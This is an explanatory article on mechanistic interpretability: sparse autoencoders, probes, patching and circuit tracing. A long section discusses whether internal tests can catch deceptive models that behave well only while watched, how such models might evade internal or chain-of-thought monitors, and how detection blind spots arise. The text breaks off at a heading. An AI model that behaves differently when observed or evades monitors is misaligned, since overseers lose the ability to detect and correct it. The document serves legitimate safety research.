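# Mechanistic interpretability as a route to AI safety, and the small labs that pursue it

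## What mechanistic interpretability studies and the tools it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numbers come from training on data, not from a programmer. The field began with networks that classify images, but most current work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of the researchers hope their work will make such systems safer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies, universities and non-profit labs, defines success in practical terms. Someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as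 controlling it more precisely.

### What a language model is made of

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are often shorter than a word. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. Each token then becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer of the model in turn revises these lists. Researchers call the list at one token's position, as the layers revise it, the residual stream.

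Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The multilayer perceptron, which contains the neurons, works on each token's list separately. A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

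The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. More generally, an activation is any number that part of the network produces while processing an input. Activations change with every token, but the weights stay the same. After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

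A model's weights start out random. The model predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Developers design this procedure but not the prediction methods that come out of it, and as Sharkey and colleagues point out, they almost never know what those methods are. The review mentions a small transformer (the type of network just described) that learned addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face. The network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers only worked this out afterwards.

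Anyone who holds a model's weights can print out every number in it. The difficulty is that the 70 billion weights in a model like Llama-3.1-70B have no labels, and nothing in the printout shows which ones matter for a given behaviour.

### Mechanisms instead of attributions

An older and larger body of work on explaining neural networks focuses on which parts of the input led to a particular output. It usually produces a saliency map, a picture that highlights the pixels or words that mattered most. These maps can be useful, but they are easy to over-interpret. Lincroft and colleagues recount that saliency maps have failed basic checks and often look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Even an accurate map covers only the input, so it could show that the word "not" affected how a network judged a film review without showing what the network did with the word.

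Sharkey and colleagues distinguish mechanistic interpretability from attribution methods, which are used to explain why a model made a particular decision. Mechanistic researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems, on the assumption that a network that handles new cases must be reusing some shared internal computation. The distinction isn't sharp, and researchers have used the term "mechanistic interpretability" inconsistently.

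The field in its present form grew out of work on image classifiers. Around 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a series of articles on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. They examined its neurons one at a time and traced the weights between them to find circuits, which are sets of connected internal parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some neurons responded to curves, and Nick Cammarata and colleagues tested their explanation of these neurons by replacing them with simple parts written by hand. Olah and others then applied the approach to language models at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, starting with transformers small enough to analyse on paper. By 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced a circuit that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, uses to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave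 a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

### Features and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things that look unrelated to a human observer, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) gives two examples: a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

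So researchers needed a unit other than the neuron, and they settled on the feature, a property of the input or of the model's own processing that the network represents internally. "This text is in Korean" might be one. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three versions and work with the one that defines a feature as any property a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, which they admit is slightly circular.

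Features are often directions in a space. The activations in one layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If each feature has its own direction in that space, the network can represent several features at once by adding their directions together, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Researchers can measure how strongly a feature is present by taking the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

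A space with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions anyway, by letting the directions overlap. The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Take three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5, so the three features, which now share two dimensions, interfere with each other. Suppose only the first feature is present, at strength 1. The activations are (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two should be 0. Because they are negative, a ReLU sets them to 0 and recovers the right answer exactly.

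When the first two features are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its true strength. When all three are present, the arrows cancel, and the activations are the same as when no features are present.

Whether the overlap is worth accepting depends on how often features appear together. If each of the three appeared independently in 1 percent of inputs, only about 1 percent of the inputs containing any of them would contain more than one. Elhage and colleagues call the overlap interference, and they call a rarely active feature sparse. They trained small networks on artificial data to see when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. With two dimensions and five features of unequal importance, the network represented only the two most important features, at right angles, when there was no sparsity. When each feature was absent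 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. For three equally important and equally sparse features, the best arrangement is the triangle above.

Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the two axes of the triangle's plane are neurons, the second neuron's activation goes up for feature 2 and down for feature 3, so it tracks both features. Researchers still dispute how much of the polysemanticity in real networks arises this way.

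### Sparse autoencoders

If features overlap like this, one would like a method for pulling them apart without knowing in advance what they are. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two steps. Write x for the list of activations at some point in the model:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + c

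The first line is the encoder. The matrix W computes one score for every entry in a dictionary of n possible features, b sets how high a score has to be before it counts, and the ReLU sets the rest to zero. The result f is a long list saying how active each entry is. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations: it adds up the entries' directions d, each in proportion to its activity, plus a constant vector c. Training adjusts W, b, c and all the directions so as to make the following loss small:

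loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared error, on the left, punishes a bad reconstruction. The sparsity penalty, on the right, punishes the use of many entries at once, and the number λ sets how much accuracy the researchers will give up for a shorter explanation. Without the penalty the exercise would be pointless, since with more directions than dimensions there are endless ways to write the same activations as a sum. (The directions have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise training could dodge the penalty by making the directions longer and the activities smaller.)

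Bricken and colleagues took a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, collected 8 billion samples of its activations, and trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries. Training does not label the entries, so a person, or now more often another language model, looks at the passages of text on which an entry is most active and proposes a label, which is still only a hypothesis. Some researchers call the entries "latents" because "feature" already has too many meanings.

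### Probes, and what they leave open

Often a researcher already knows what to look for, and then a dictionary of everything is overkill. A probe is a simple classifier, trained on activations to tell whether a given property is present. For a yes-or-no property the standard form is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at the chosen layer. The list w holds one weight per activation, so w·h is a weighted vote, and b moves the threshold. The sigmoid function squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1: a total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. To train a probe for Korean, one runs the model on many passages that someone has labelled as Korean or not, records h each time, and fits w and b to the labels. The model's own weights don't change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who used a version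 for more than two classes, compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

Probes take little compute to train, but they find only what someone has thought to label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces a deeper limitation to the procedure. The model learns its task first, and the probe later learns a different task from a frozen copy of the activations. A successful probe therefore shows that the probe can use the information in the activations, but not whether the model does. Belinkov describes an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues in which every training example had the same value for a certain property, so the model had no reason to track it, yet a probe could still learn to read the property from the activations.

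The same is true of other ways of reading a model. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations directly into scores for each word in the vocabulary, as if that layer were the last. Lincroft and colleagues apply it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third at the position of "Tower". This is suggestive, but later layers might not use that information.

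Finding out what a model uses requires changing something and observing the effect. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT, a Google language model that fills in words from context. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, removed the components of the activations along the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common answer, then had BERT predict words from the altered activations.

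The original probe correctly identified whether a word begins a phrase 85 percent of the time, against 59 percent for guessing. Removing this information left BERT's word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 percent. For the coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on), the probe was right 92 percent of the time, and removing the information cut word prediction accuracy from 94 to 62 percent. Removing the same number of random directions only cut it to 90 percent, so the damage came mostly from which directions were removed, not how many. Probes could therefore detect both properties, but only part of speech mattered to the output. The experiment altered the last layer, though, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

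### Steering, patching and circuits

Removal is one kind of intervention. Steering adds something instead:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is again the list of activations at some layer, v is a direction, and α sets how hard to push, with a negative α pushing the other way. The remaining layers then run as usual on h′. A common way to find v is to average the activations over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Another is to take a direction from an SAE's dictionary. If pushing along a supposed Korean direction makes the model answer in Korean, the later layers evidently respond to that direction. Superposition complicates this test, because pushing along one arrow of the triangle by α also lowers the readings of the other two by α/2. A large α can also produce activations that would never occur in ordinary use. The result then shows what the model can be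 made to do, but it is weaker evidence of what the model normally does.

Activation patching avoids much of this problem by inserting activations that the model itself produced on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that place carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The researcher repeats the test for other places in the network.

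The choice of the second prompt affects which parts of the model patching picks out. Both prompts here are English sentences about where a landmark is, so the comparison excludes the parts that deal with English or with landmarks in general. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead pick out the parts that track the language. Ablation, a cruder method, sets activations to zero, which destroys all the information they carry.

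Patching is also the main tool for finding circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda give the invented example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, one of several units that make up the attention part of a layer, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the score of "Prize". The second prompt for patching consists of two random words.

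Copying the neuron's activation from the Nobel run into the random-word run restores "Prize", so that activation is *sufficient*. Copying only the head's output does not, because the neuron still lacks the input from "Peace". Copying either component's activation from the random-word run into the Nobel run breaks the answer, so both are *necessary*, though the first kind of test alone would have missed the head.

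A test for necessity can also miss parts that the model uses, because if either of two parts can do a job alone, disabling just one changes nothing. Real models contain backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then partly take over. In work by Thomas McGrath and colleagues that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. An intervention that changes the output is therefore good evidence that the model uses a part, at least on prompts like those tested, but an unchanged output is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

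## Why understanding a model's internals might make it safer

Developers want their models to be aligned, which means pursuing the goals the developers intend. They usually check this by putting a model in many situations and observing its behaviour. Such tests are called black-box methods because they use only the model's inputs and outputs. Their known weakness is that a model with other goals might recognise the test and behave well until it ends. The main safety argument for interpretability is that white-box methods, which also use the model's weights and activations, could detect such a model.

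Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, gives the argument in its simplest form. A capable enough deceiver can produce any output its testers hope for, but faking its internal processing seems much harder, so testers have to look inside. Neel Nanda, who has an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe this and now disagrees. The argument needs four premises:

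1. Behaviour under test can't separate an aligned model from one that behaves well because it recognises the test.
2. The difference between the two lies in their internals.
3. Researchers can read the internals well enough to find the difference.
4. What they find can change a decision, such as whether to release the model.

### Two models that pass the same tests

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025) compares behavioural tests for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be useful, but nobody would rely on them. Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, also runs such tests.

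A commenter on Nanda's post described the limit of testing more precisely. If a safe model and a dangerous one produce identical results in a test, testers can't use those results to tell them apart. This wouldn't matter if both models gave safe results on every possible input, so the problem comes entirely from inputs the testers haven't tried.

Nanda thinks black-box testers can do more than this argument implies. They can edit a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, so that the model seems to have already concluded that nobody is testing it. They can question many copies of a model, which cannot coordinate their answers, and compare the results. They can also build honeypots, situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. The best reply is that these methods may look strong because of the models researchers have tried them on. As another commenter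 noted, companies work much harder to make a commercial model seem friendly than researchers do with an experimental one, so a commercial model's outputs may be a worse guide to the processes that produce them.

A model's weights and its input together fix the probability of every output, so if two models of the same design respond differently to the same input, their weights must differ. But their activations during a test need not differ in any revealing way. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) makes this point with a passage from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do if it wakes up in a jungle, and a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power need not be thinking about one. It may have learned only that doing what the overseer wants works while there is an overseer. In that case, a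 researcher who searches the model's activations for a deceptive plan won't find one, because the model hasn't formed it yet.

Segerie adds that some of a model's reasoning can happen outside it. If a model follows the instructions in a book, the book explains its behaviour better than the weights do. Researchers could answer both points by constructing the jungle or supplying the book, then reading the model's activations. But they can do this only for situations someone has thought of, which is also a limit of behavioural testing.

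### The value of a second test

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are deceptive, and all 1,000 pass a behavioural test. Because deceptive models pass as often as sound ones, the developer learns nothing from the result, and the chance that any one model is deceptive stays at 10 percent.

Now add an internal test that flags 80 percent of deceptive models and, wrongly, 5 percent of sound ones. It misses 20 of the 100 deceptive models and passes 855 of the 900 sound ones. Of the 875 models that pass, 20 are deceptive, which is about 2.3 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula, where s is the share of deceptive models that the test flags and f is the share of sound ones:

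P(deceptive | pass) = 0.1(1 − s) / [0.1(1 − s) + 0.9(1 − f)] = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 0.023

The test flags 80 deceptive models and 45 sound ones, so a flagged model has only a 64 percent chance of being deceptive.

All this assumes that the internal test works equally well on every deceptive model. Suppose instead that half of them resemble the robot before the jungle. Nothing in their activations during the test gives them away, so the test flags them only as often as it flags sound models, 5 percent of the time. On average it now misses 10 of the 50 detectable deceivers and 47.5 of the 50 undetectable ones, and the chance of deception after a pass is 57.5 / 912.5, or 6.3 percent. The gain shrinks steadily as the blind spot grows:

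| Share of deceptive models that neither test can detect | Chance of deception after passing both tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 6.3% |
| 75% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 10% |

A developer who didn't know about the blind spot would still believe the figure was 2.3 percent. The blind spot could easily go unnoticed, because to measure a detection rate of 80 percent, researchers need models they already know to be deceptive. They usually know this because they noticed the deception in the models' behaviour or trained the models to deceive. The sample therefore excludes models that became deceptive on their own and fooled every behavioural test.

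Amodei also wants the two tests to stay independent. He likens interpretability to a test set, the examples that researchers hold back from training so they can evaluate a model fairly. He argues that developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a model on interpretability results, and shouldn't consult them too often while adjusting a training run, because each check leaks a little information into the training.

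### From Olah's audits to Amodei's brain scan

The argument predates the current generation of language models. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) described how Olah thought interpretability could help with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Olah commented on the post that the account was pretty accurate.

Olah listed four benefits, starting with the most important. First, researchers could inspect a trained model before release and, if it had learned something dangerous, discard it and try again. Second, engineers who understood why one model works could design the next deliberately instead of by trial and error. Third, researchers could give a model feedback on how it reached an answer, as teachers do when they ask students to show their work. Fourth, people could use AI as a microscope, studying what a model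 had learned about the world and acting on it themselves instead of letting the model act. Olah doubted that microscopes could compete with AI agents, and he was mostly counting on the other three benefits.

His team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered an image classifier, for example to make it label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher then had to find the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. Hubinger said audits could help a lot as long as the model wasn't actively trying to deceive the tools. By 2023, Segerie described auditing for deception, which Hubinger's condition had excluded, as the main motivation for interpretability work.

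People already disagreed the year before about whether a deceptive model could fool a test of its internals. While at Anthropic, Nanda (2022) collected 19 arguments for interpretability in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. A small group of people scored them, though Nanda warned readers not to take the scores seriously. The most popular argument was that interpretability speeds up other alignment research by showing why a model gives bad answers. Auditing for deception came second, and helping rival developers trust one another's systems came last.

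The group disagreed about whether the scan would catch deceptive models that know about it. Nanda suspected that because a model gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, a deceiver whose outputs are flawless might still be easy to detect from its internals. He wrote that if aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think a deceptive thought without their noticing. Others thought avoiding detection might not be so hard, because a model could learn to rely on stock thoughts that lead to harmful actions without thinking deceptively when it acts. If they are right, the 80 percent in the example is too high for the models that matter most.

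Amodei's essay of April 2025 describes Anthropic's long-run aim as something like a brain scan, or an "MRI for AI", with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model past its safeguards). Developers would scan a model, correct its training and scan again, much as doctors scan a patient before and after treatment. Amodei would bet strongly on reaching this point within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). Anthropic's nearer goal is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

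Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his figures, the full scan could arrive three to nine years after the systems for which it is most needed, and only the more modest goal has a chance of being met on time. The essay therefore discusses ways to gain time at length. Amodei wanted more researchers to join the field, governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, and controls on chip exports to China, so that democracies would have a lead of a year or two and could use part of it for interpretability. Anthropic had by then found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

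### Reading the internals

In 2025, Nanda mainly disputes the premise that researchers can read a model's internals well enough. He calls the usual argument for interpretability an isolated demand for rigour, because it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Superposition and errors in current tools prevent researchers from drawing very confident conclusions, even about models that aren't deceptive. When a commenter asked whether probes might do better, he said he would be shocked if they could detect anything with more than 99 percent confidence on unfamiliar inputs and new generations of models.

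Nanda loosely defines high reliability as a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe. In the invented example, a test would have to flag about 99 percent of deceptive models, with no shared blind spot, to reduce the chance that a passing model is deceptive to 0.1 percent.

The best reply is that a test can fall far short of this standard and still be worth having. The 80 percent test leaves a good deal of risk, but it catches four out of five deceptive models that would otherwise have got through. Nanda accepts this. He wants to combine several imperfect methods, and he values interpretability because it may fail in different cases from the others. He had set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, but then conceded that Amodei's essay doesn't go that far.

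Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, draw on the study of complex systems to challenge the same premise. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation were accurate, the model could probably have been far smaller. A shorter description leaves out the edge cases, where risks often arise.

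In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components involved in one task. When the task's format changed slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance.

According to Hubinger, Olah expected a full explanation of a network to be very long, perhaps the size of the Linux kernel (the core of an operating system), but still understandable to people willing to put in the work. A safety test may not need a full explanation, because it checks only one thing about the model.

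Hendrycks and Hiscott's own proposal fits this reply quite well. They favour representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without working out the mechanism behind them, and they report that it can make models more honest. This method also reads internals, so their criticism applies to tracing mechanisms piece by piece, not to white-box methods in general. The point about edge cases is harder to answer. Deception that occurs only in rare circumstances is an edge case, and a simplified description of the model might leave it out.

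### The assumption of human-understandable structure

A more basic question is whether networks contain anything that people could understand. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" to the assumption that humans can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise to new cases. They defend the field, but they consider this assumption a conjecture, and they think the whole project is intractable if it is false.

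Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect neural networks to contain structure because the world that produces their training data has structure. An ideal pendulum, for example, follows a law, so an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of its positions. Training data inherits such regularities, and a network that does well on data it has never seen must have learned some of them, whereas a network trained on randomised data can only memorise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore argue that the computation inside a successful network is already an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers must extract. To succeed, the steps of the extracted explanation have to match the network's activations layer by layer, not just produce the same final answers.

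This is a good reason to expect some kind of structure, but there is much less support for the further claim that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves observe that a zip file is no easier to understand than the original, and that some networks memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. Hendrycks and Hiscott think the model's operations may not be based on a neat set of human concepts.

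Olah expected a model's interpretability to depend on how capable it is. In Hubinger's account, very simple models are easy to interpret, and somewhat larger ones are hard because their concepts are confused, as they lack the capacity for clear ones. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer, up to about human level. Beyond that, the concepts stay clear but become increasingly alien to humans. The evidence was thin and came from image classifiers, where InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet.

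In a comment reviewing the post, Daniel Filan objected that a network could use human-like concepts that nobody can recover. People's concepts are easy for other people to understand, yet neuroscientists can't simply read them off the brain's wiring. His test case was the game of go. Players had learned a lot from watching programs stronger than AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program, but as far as he knew they had learned nothing new from the programs' internals. Olah was more hopeful about alien concepts. He thought people could learn them with effort, and that stranger ones would take more.

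Even a complete understanding of a model's internals might not let us predict its behavior. *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that running a complex agent in an environment may be the most efficient way to find out what it will do there. That would be a serious problem for anyone who hopes to forecast a model's every action, but less so for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model distinguishes between being watched and not being watched.

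### From a reading to a decision

Segerie doubts that researchers who could read a model's features would know what to do next, because a feature isn't good or bad in itself. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at spotting danger. A model's awareness of its own situation probably consists of features for ordinary things, such as the date, its location and what its users need, and removing them would make it worse at its job. A complete list of features therefore wouldn't show which models to withhold.

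Context helps an auditor interpret the concepts active inside a model. A commenter under Nanda's post gave the example of a model that activates advanced bioengineering concepts while writing a cake recipe. Neither the concepts nor the recipe is suspicious alone, but together they give an auditor a reason to investigate.

Segerie also thinks that anything people want to do with interpretability is probably easier to do without it. If DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a model, he would guess that researchers had found it by ordinary prompting. He prefers to monitor the chain of thought, because the first models able to plan a catastrophe would probably have to reason in writing. He gave this hypothesis about a 60 percent chance of being true, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed it, gave it 20 percent.

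A critic commenting on Segerie's post said he had asserted the value of his alternatives without arguing for it. A more specific objection is that monitoring a chain of thought works only if people can read it. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and future models may reason in an internal code, which researchers call neuralese, instead of words. One commenter who works on AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are deceptive, told Nanda that his group's research basically assumed readable reasoning would be unavailable.

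Internal evidence becomes more valuable as models' reasoning becomes harder to read. If a monitor reading the chains of thought of the 1,000 models catches 70 of the 100 deceivers without flagging any sound models, and the internal test still catches 80 percent of the remaining deceivers, the test finds another 24. If the chains of thought become unreadable and the monitor catches none, the same test finds 80. Nanda regards chain-of-thought monitoring as the easier opportunity for now, partly because a model working at the limit of its abilities probably has to write down its intermediate steps. The argument for internal evidence also assumes that internal tests keep working on the new kind of reasoning. Some commenters thought neuralese would be at least partly interpretable, but none of them had shown it.

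Successful interpretability could also do harm. Segerie argues that it may speed up AI development, citing work in which knowledge of a model's internal copying mechanism led to better architectures. Olah accepted this risk in 2019 and bet that the benefits would outweigh it. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, supported that view in the comments on Hubinger's post, arguing that people usually get things that are useful and do what they want by understanding how the parts work.

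Internal evidence also has to persuade people who would rather release the model. The control researcher doubted that it would. Amodei, by contrast, expects interpretability to be the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence that an AI system is dangerous. The invented test gives the doubt some support, because 36 percent of the models it flags are sound, and a company with a lot of money at stake could easily dispute the result. A flag is more useful as a lead that helps testers decide what kind of situation to construct, so that they can settle the question by observing the model's behaviour.

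Clearing a model for release is harder than finding something wrong with it. Segerie warns that interpretability can give researchers a false sense of control, and Nanda asks how anyone could prove that a network contains no deceptive circuit, and whether that would require understanding 90 percent of the network or 99.99 percent. One commenter suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part. Another replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had captured more than about 20 to 50 percent of the tiny part of a model it dealt with. Nanda added that many pieces which make sense individually might still combine into something nobody expects. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December 2025 Nanda's team had turned from complete explanation to work that it could check against specific safety problems.

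## Attempts to explain a whole network

Nanda's team gave up on explaining a whole network, but other researchers have kept trying. They need to divide the network into parts that people can understand, then show that together the parts produce the same output as the network. Much of the disagreement is about which parts to use. From 2023 the most popular choice was the dictionary of features that a sparse autoencoder learns. Some researchers now split up the weights instead. In October 2026 a pioneer of the field argued that people can understand the neurons, which most of his colleagues had abandoned.

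### Dictionaries of features

An SAE takes the activations from one place in a model and returns a short list of active dictionary entries. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, these entries were much easier for a person to understand than individual neurons. A rater scored neurons and entries out of 14, according to how well a hypothesis fitted the text that activated them. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis, while a typical entry scored 12. Some entries responded to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences.

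In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this would work on a commercial model by training dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One entry was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge, in English or another language, and when it processed a photograph of the bridge. When the researchers held that entry at ten times its usual maximum, Claude claimed to be the bridge. The result interested people who work on safety because other entries responded to insecure code, flattery and lying.

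The dictionary was far from complete. Claude could list every London borough, but the researchers found entries for only about 60 percent of them. Yet about 65 percent of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left much of the extra room unused.

### Where the dictionaries fail

The activations that an SAE rebuilds never quite match the originals. Researchers test how much the error matters by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and running the remaining layers on them. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4, the altered model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Someone who understood every entry would therefore understand a noticeably weaker model than GPT-4, one without the abilities that depend on what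 the dictionary leaves out.

The list of entries also changes with the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a single entry for base64, a code that turns files into strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one of which responded mainly to digits. Researchers call this feature splitting. The splitting does little harm if the new entries are just finer versions of the old one, but it means that no dictionary size gives a definitive list of a model's features.

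Feature absorption does more damage, because it makes labels wrong. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied an entry that seemed to respond to words beginning with S. It stayed silent on "short", which had an entry of its own. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the directions for "begins with S" and "is the word short" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word has both properties, so its activations are (1, 1), and there are two ways to rebuild them:

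- with one entry for each property, both at strength 1, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2
- with a single diagonal entry, (0.71, 0.71), at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41

Both are equally accurate, but the diagonal entry incurs a smaller penalty, so training favours it and the general entry stops activating on that word. An entry labelled "deception" could have similar gaps, and an auditor who checked only the passages where it is active would miss them.

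Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. With dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, two SAEs shared only 30 percent of their entries. If SAEs simply uncovered the model's own features, the overlap should be much larger.

Labels are often too neat as well. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of an entry labelled "God" that also responds to awe-inspiring text or to text with no logical connection to God. By 2025 researchers had found that SAEs tend to perform worse than simple probes on practical tasks, and that SAEs trained on random networks can look surprisingly good.

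Better training might fix some of these faults. But *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. Even if a network's computation breaks down into basic variables, many of them might not match any human concept.

### Tracing a single answer

A dictionary lists what is present at one point in a model but doesn't show how one thing leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace these connections. They trained a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) from their inputs. Each entry reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives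 a replacement model, with dictionary entries in place of neurons.

On its own, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer test model, the version with the largest transcoder had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of the prompts. The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for one prompt at a time. They add back the error at every layer and token position, and they reuse the original model's attention patterns for that prompt, which determine how much information each token takes from each earlier one. The corrected version gives exactly the original output.

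With attention fixed, one entry's effect on another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. An entry with activity 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 contributes 1 to the entry at the other end, and the contributions to each entry add up. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph, discard the weak ones and group similar entries by hand.

The researchers prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the resulting graph, entries about Dallas lead to entries about Texas, which combine with entries about capitals to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas entries and put in those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model therefore works out the state as an intermediate step, at least on this prompt.

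Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They made that judgement themselves, and they hadn't drawn the prompts at random. A prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work, and even a successful graph captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. Because the method copies the attention patterns, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence but not why the attention head attended to "Dallas". Each graph also explains only one answer. Predicting what a model will do on a new input requires an explanation based on parts that stay the same from one prompt to the next, and the weights are the only parts that do.

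### Splitting the weights

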